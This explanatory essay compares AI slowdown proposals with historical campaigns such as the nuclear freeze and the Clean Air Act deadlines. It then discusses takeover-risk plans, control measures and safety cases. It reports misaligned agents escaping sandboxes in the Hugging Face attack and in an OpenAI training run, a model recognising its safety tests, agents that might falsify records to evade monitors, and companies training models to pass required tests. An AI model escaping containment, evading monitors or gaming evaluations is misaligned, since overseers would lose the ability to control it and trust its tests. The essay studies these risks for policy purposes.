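The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had a similar mass following in the early 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That year voters approved freeze resolutions in nine of the ten states that voted on them statewide.

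The House of Representatives passed its own nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but within weeks it approved money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984 against a candidate who supported it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever adopted it.

But Reagan softened his language, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about the reasons. Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to public pressure in America and Europe. Others emphasise Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, his military build-up or Gorbachev's reforms. These explanations are compatible, since public pressure may have led a president who already wanted a treaty to act sooner.

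Campaigners for an AI treaty have reason to study how the nuclear freeze became popular. Randall Forsberg's demand was easy to understand and applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union. Polls in 1982 found that large majorities supported a freeze, but that most people would oppose one if the other side could cheat undetected. Support for an AI pause may also depend on whether inspectors can catch violations.

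### The movement against nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power had more success in stopping what they opposed. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at the Seabrook construction site in New Hampshire in 1977. On Long Island, a utility completed the Shoreham plant for more than $5 billion, but Suffolk County concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to help plan for an emergency. The plant never operated commercially.

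American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, but historians dispute how much protesters contributed. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had soared. New orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Protests and lawsuits probably had some effect, partly by causing delays that raised costs further.

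After Three Mile Island, regulators and the industry made existing reactors safer by improving operators' training, redesigning control rooms and sharing reports of faults. Cancelling planned reactors did not contribute to this, and utilities burned more coal in place of the nuclear power they never built. Coal smoke kills people every year. Germany later closed working reactors, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was causing about 1,100 deaths a year.

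Blocking a data centre would also leave existing AI models in use and could push developers towards a country with weaker rules. But the comparison is unfair to people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They would see blocking it as a mistake only if the substitute technology were extraordinarily harmful.

Opponents of nuclear power in California won a law in 1976 that barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose permanently of highly radioactive waste. The United States still has no permanent repository, so the ban remains in effect. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had an economic reason for it. If Congress preempts state laws on AI safety, states might similarly keep some power over data centres by regulating land use and electricity.

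### Deadlines and tests

Public pressure can also force an industry to solve a technical problem. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. That December, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% by the middle of the decade. The industry said it could not meet the deadlines, and the government postponed them several times. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and these greatly reduced pollution.

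Congress could set that target because engineers already knew how to measure exhaust. Voters could also demand a deadline for AI safety and press Congress to fund research and give outside experts access to models. But a vote cannot determine whether a model that passed its tests has a hidden aim. If companies faced a deadline before a reliable test existed, they would have a strong reason to train their models to pass whatever test the law required.

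A campaign to stop AI development does not need a test of safety until governments consider letting companies resume. The 2025 statement calls for waiting until there is a scientific consensus on safety, and public support cannot replace that consensus.

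## How do a slowdown and technical research depend on each other?

A slowdown would give researchers the time they need to reach a consensus on safety. But if nobody used a five-year pause to study AI systems, companies would resume work knowing no more than before, probably with better chips. Governments also need research to justify a slowdown and later to judge whether companies can safely speed up again.

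OpenAI went through this cycle on a small scale in 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff using a new model for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

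OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack. The repairs may have worked for that model, but OpenAI had been running its hacking tests without the monitoring software it already had. The company also decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough. More ambitious plans would give researchers more time and let outsiders make some of those decisions.

### Greenblatt's five plans

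In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, sets out five plans for different levels of political will. Several end in a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
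| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the country is ahead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on alignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | No secured lead, and limited computing power | Get useful research out of the models and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

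Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each of the four steps from Plan E to Plan A therefore lowers the risk by 17 percentage points on average, though some steps may lower it much more than others.

Although Plan A is by far the safest, Greenblatt recommends that people work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A rough calculation shows how this could make sense. Suppose the world is heading for Plan D, and each step up to a safer plan lowers the risk by 17 percentage points. A campaign with a 1% chance of achieving Plan A would reduce the expected risk by about 0.5 points, while a project with a 5% chance of moving one company up to Plan C would reduce it by 0.85. The campaign would be better if its chance were 2%. People who agree with Greenblatt about the risks can therefore disagree about what to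 do if they judge the politics differently.

These percentages are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post on the blog thezvi. That is a good record, but contest questions are answered within months, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers.

The 68 points also measure more than the value of time, because governments that could cooperate for ten years would probably be more careful in other ways too. A less cooperative world that got the same ten years might not be as safe.

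### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the main stages:

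1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
2. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Engineers would need one to two years to get the monitoring technology ready.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts and set these models to work on alignment and other problems.
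5. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the models are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as a nuclear launch. Elected and party leaders still make policy.

The models that do the research in the fourth stage may be misaligned, so the plan relies on control, which means restricting a system so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour and alert people. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops development below that level.

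However, controlling a model does not guarantee that its research is good. A confined model could still produce a persuasive but faulty proof of safety, and human reviewers might miss the fault. The plan gives reviewers years to check, and models from rival developers might catch each other's errors.

#### Cheating

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, estimate that about 99% of these chips are in large data centres that countries could declare. They say the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

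If 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expected a search to miss around a million, or 5%. Even 300,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days if one project held them all and each matched an H100 running at half speed.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage. The declared projects would keep growing in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States alone in 2032, or over 16,000 for every hidden chip.

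This is a fairly good reason to think that a cheat would not overtake everyone else. But a project that is years behind could still build a misaligned model that escapes, so the lead gives less protection against accidents. *Additional research for Plan A* also reports substantial uncertainty about the group's calculation, and that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

#### The spread of dangerous knowledge

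Plan A would require developers to make their research ideas fully public. Outsiders could then notice dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* puts the appeal this way in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Companies would also find it harder to hide a breakthrough or a secret loyalty.

A commenter on the group's announcement objected that somebody might publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, after which inspecting data centres would no longer help. The commenter wanted restrictions like those on nuclear weapons research, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for spreading what they learned. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

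Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not fully solve the problem either. If American and Chinese inspectors both knew of an extremely efficient method, each government could use it without the other finding out.

The scenario partly deals with this by slowing algorithmic improvements and letting progress come mainly from more chips. Inspectors can count chips, whereas a cheat can use a better algorithm as soon as it learns of one. How long this works depends on how much of the research needs large computers. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but Scher found that about half the innovations in two leading models came from small experiments. Both could be right if the innovations that need large computers account for most of the gains.

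#### Political feasibility

The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while China pursues its own interests. Because China is behind, it would have a reason to sign an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level. But American leaders could refuse because they would lose their lead.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that savvier people might turn it into something compelling.

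The first reactions to a much milder proposal support Semafor's doubts. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, though, Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, so some cooperation between them is possible.

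They would also have to agree on how high to set the limits on computing power and robots. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, this would probably be the hardest part of the deal. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has.

#### What happens if the agreement collapses

Scott Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that an AI agreement will collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The two START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades. But Russia suspended its participation in the second in 2023, and it expired in 2026. He concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

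Plan A's reliance on more chips makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Its limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents is about 250 times the number of frontier chips in the world today, so a race that resumed in the 2030s could be far faster than the one the agreement had stopped. The scenario tries to deter such a race by putting each side's newest computers where the other could reach them. One commenter would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Under that approach, a collapse would leave each country with less computing power, but secret projects would benefit more from each new algorithm.

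### Safety cases

Under any of these plans, somebody has to decide when development can continue. One way to present the evidence is a structured argument called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that industries where accidents are deadly have long used safety cases. Britain, for example, made operators of offshore oil platforms submit them after a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

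A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a platform's crew could escape a fire. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that, if all true, would establish it. Tests, calculations and records provide evidence for each. A reviewer looks for gaps and decides whether to accept the case. Legislators can say which claims a company must establish and how much risk is acceptable, but they need researchers to find out whether the claims are true.

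Suppose a company has paused the training of its hacking agents and wants to resume. It claims that if any agent contacts a computer outside the training environment, the whole run will stop within five minutes. Its case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will rarely find a way out | Skilled hackers and other AI models spent a month trying | Did they attack shared services, such as the package store in the Hugging Face attack? |
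| A monitor will notice any outside contact | Engineers staged 1,000 escapes, and the monitor caught them all | Would it catch an agent that falsified its records? |
| An alert will stop the run automatically | Staff triggered 200 alerts without warning, and every run stopped in time | Did copies of the agent on other machines stop too? |

The reviewer should also check the arithmetic. A monitor that misses none of 1,000 staged escapes could still miss up to about 0.3% of real ones. At that miss rate, if one escape attempt in 1,000 gets through the sandbox, about three attempts in a million would both succeed and go unnoticed. In a training run with 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such escape would be 26%. This estimate assumes the two safeguards fail independently, but an agent clever enough to find a new way out may also be good at avoiding the monitor.

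The company can make this case without knowing what its agents value, and an outsider could prove it wrong. The third claim, for example, would have been false for OpenAI's training run of 20 September, which continued for two hours after the company noticed the escape.

The case would become less convincing as the agents grew more capable. Eventually the company would have to argue that the agents would not try to escape even if they could, and no existing test can establish that. Research on interpretability and hidden aims may determine how far companies can advance beyond agents they can contain.

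#### Would safety cases slow anyone down?

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a popular industry proposal to make companies halt development if outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to let companies continue. He argues that companies would probably carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval.

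This happened with a British Nimrod patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the hazard. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared and checked the case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades.

A reviewer who finds the gaps also needs the power to stop the company. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. She says the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

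Westover also objects that a safety case for each release would come too late. A company's methods can be stolen before it releases anything, and a promise to stop only when danger is near leaves little time to negotiate with China. Legislators could partly address this by requiring a safety case before training as well as before release, and by requiring it to cover theft. Timing would still be a problem, because a treaty takes much longer to arrange than a halt at one company.

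He would rather start with limits that don't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or cut the computing power they use for that research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. An inspector could check compliance with either limit far more easily than an argument about a model's aims.

But a fixed limit doesn't show when companies can safely go faster. If it ends on a set date, development may resume with the danger unchanged. If it has no end date, companies will want to know what they must prove to get it lifted. Governments could therefore start with a simple limit while researchers work out what a convincing safety case would require. Westover also wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, but he doesn't think a slowdown should wait for it.

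### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Since nobody can yet write a good test for when to lift a limit, any law passed soon will have flaws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still calls for "meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), and says OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts.

Independent writers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, perhaps after more incidents. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out how to do it by then. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommend steps now that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overblown.

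Critics fear that a weak law would satisfy the public and leave the danger in place. When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November, Representative Greg Casar answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, supports requiring risk reports and audits but says companies could game them. The post adds that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy.

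History has examples of both outcomes. The ozone treaty that governments signed in 1985 set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but within seven years they had agreed to phase out the main ones. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout and the public campaign against testing both declined, but the Americans and Soviets then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted before the treaty. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

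The test ban removed the harm that worried people most, but the arms race continued. A law requiring AI companies to stop their agents from attacking outsiders could have the same effect, since the public might lose interest while models became more capable. The ozone treaty did not remove a visible harm, so people had no reason to stop campaigning. It also set up regular meetings and scientific cooperation, which governments later used to agree on limits.

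A weak AI law is more likely to help if it creates something a stronger law would need. Incident reports, chip records and trained inspectors would be useful to a government that later wanted a treaty. A certificate that a model is safe would not help that government, and companies could use it to argue that no further law was necessary.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good answer for what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying alignment in them was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

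He gives two reasons for acting now. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it helps build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents can do. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits before seeking agreement with countries such as China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, and states could pass stricter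 laws. Anthropic's leaked October draft was weaker on both points. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

#### How much time would his proposals gain?

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle values from wide ranges.

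Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If the company continues it, Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

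None of these measures comes close to a year. If the effect grew in proportion to the waiting period, gaining a year would take a wait of roughly 7 to 15 months, depending on the milestone. Even if it doesn't, Congress would need a much stricter rule than Amodei's to give researchers the time he wants.

A longer American slowdown would also use up the country's lead over China, which Westover estimates at several months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind took a year to catch up after the leader stopped. The United States might therefore gain the first of Amodei's two years on its own, but the second would probably require an agreement with China or much more effective restrictions on China's chip supply.

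#### What could researchers finish in that time?

Amodei would use the time from a slowdown for better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies could probably improve their operations within months. OpenAI improved its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

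A year or two should also be enough to answer many questions that researchers already know how to ask. They could test whether the gains from automated alignment research last through months of further training, and outside teams could repeat companies' tests. Engineers might finish the equipment for inspecting data centres, which would make a longer international slowdown easier to enforce.

Progress in interpretability is harder to predict. With two years, researchers might develop reliable tools for detecting evaluation awareness, or tools that work on one kind of model and fail on the next. They have no method for listing all of a model's aims, so nobody can say how long it would take to develop one.

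Lifland doubts that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Enhancing human intelligence during a halt, as MIRI hopes to do, would take even longer. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant thought that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 30 years.

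Amodei's comparison with bacteria also applies to his own proposal. Today's models may be a poor guide to superintelligence, just as the models of 2023 were a poor guide to today's. Spending two years studying today's models would be most useful if companies then built only slightly more capable systems and tested the findings on them before going further. Plan A tries to do this by stopping at the level of the best human experts. But if companies used the two years to prepare for a much larger jump in capability, researchers would again have to guess whether their findings still held.
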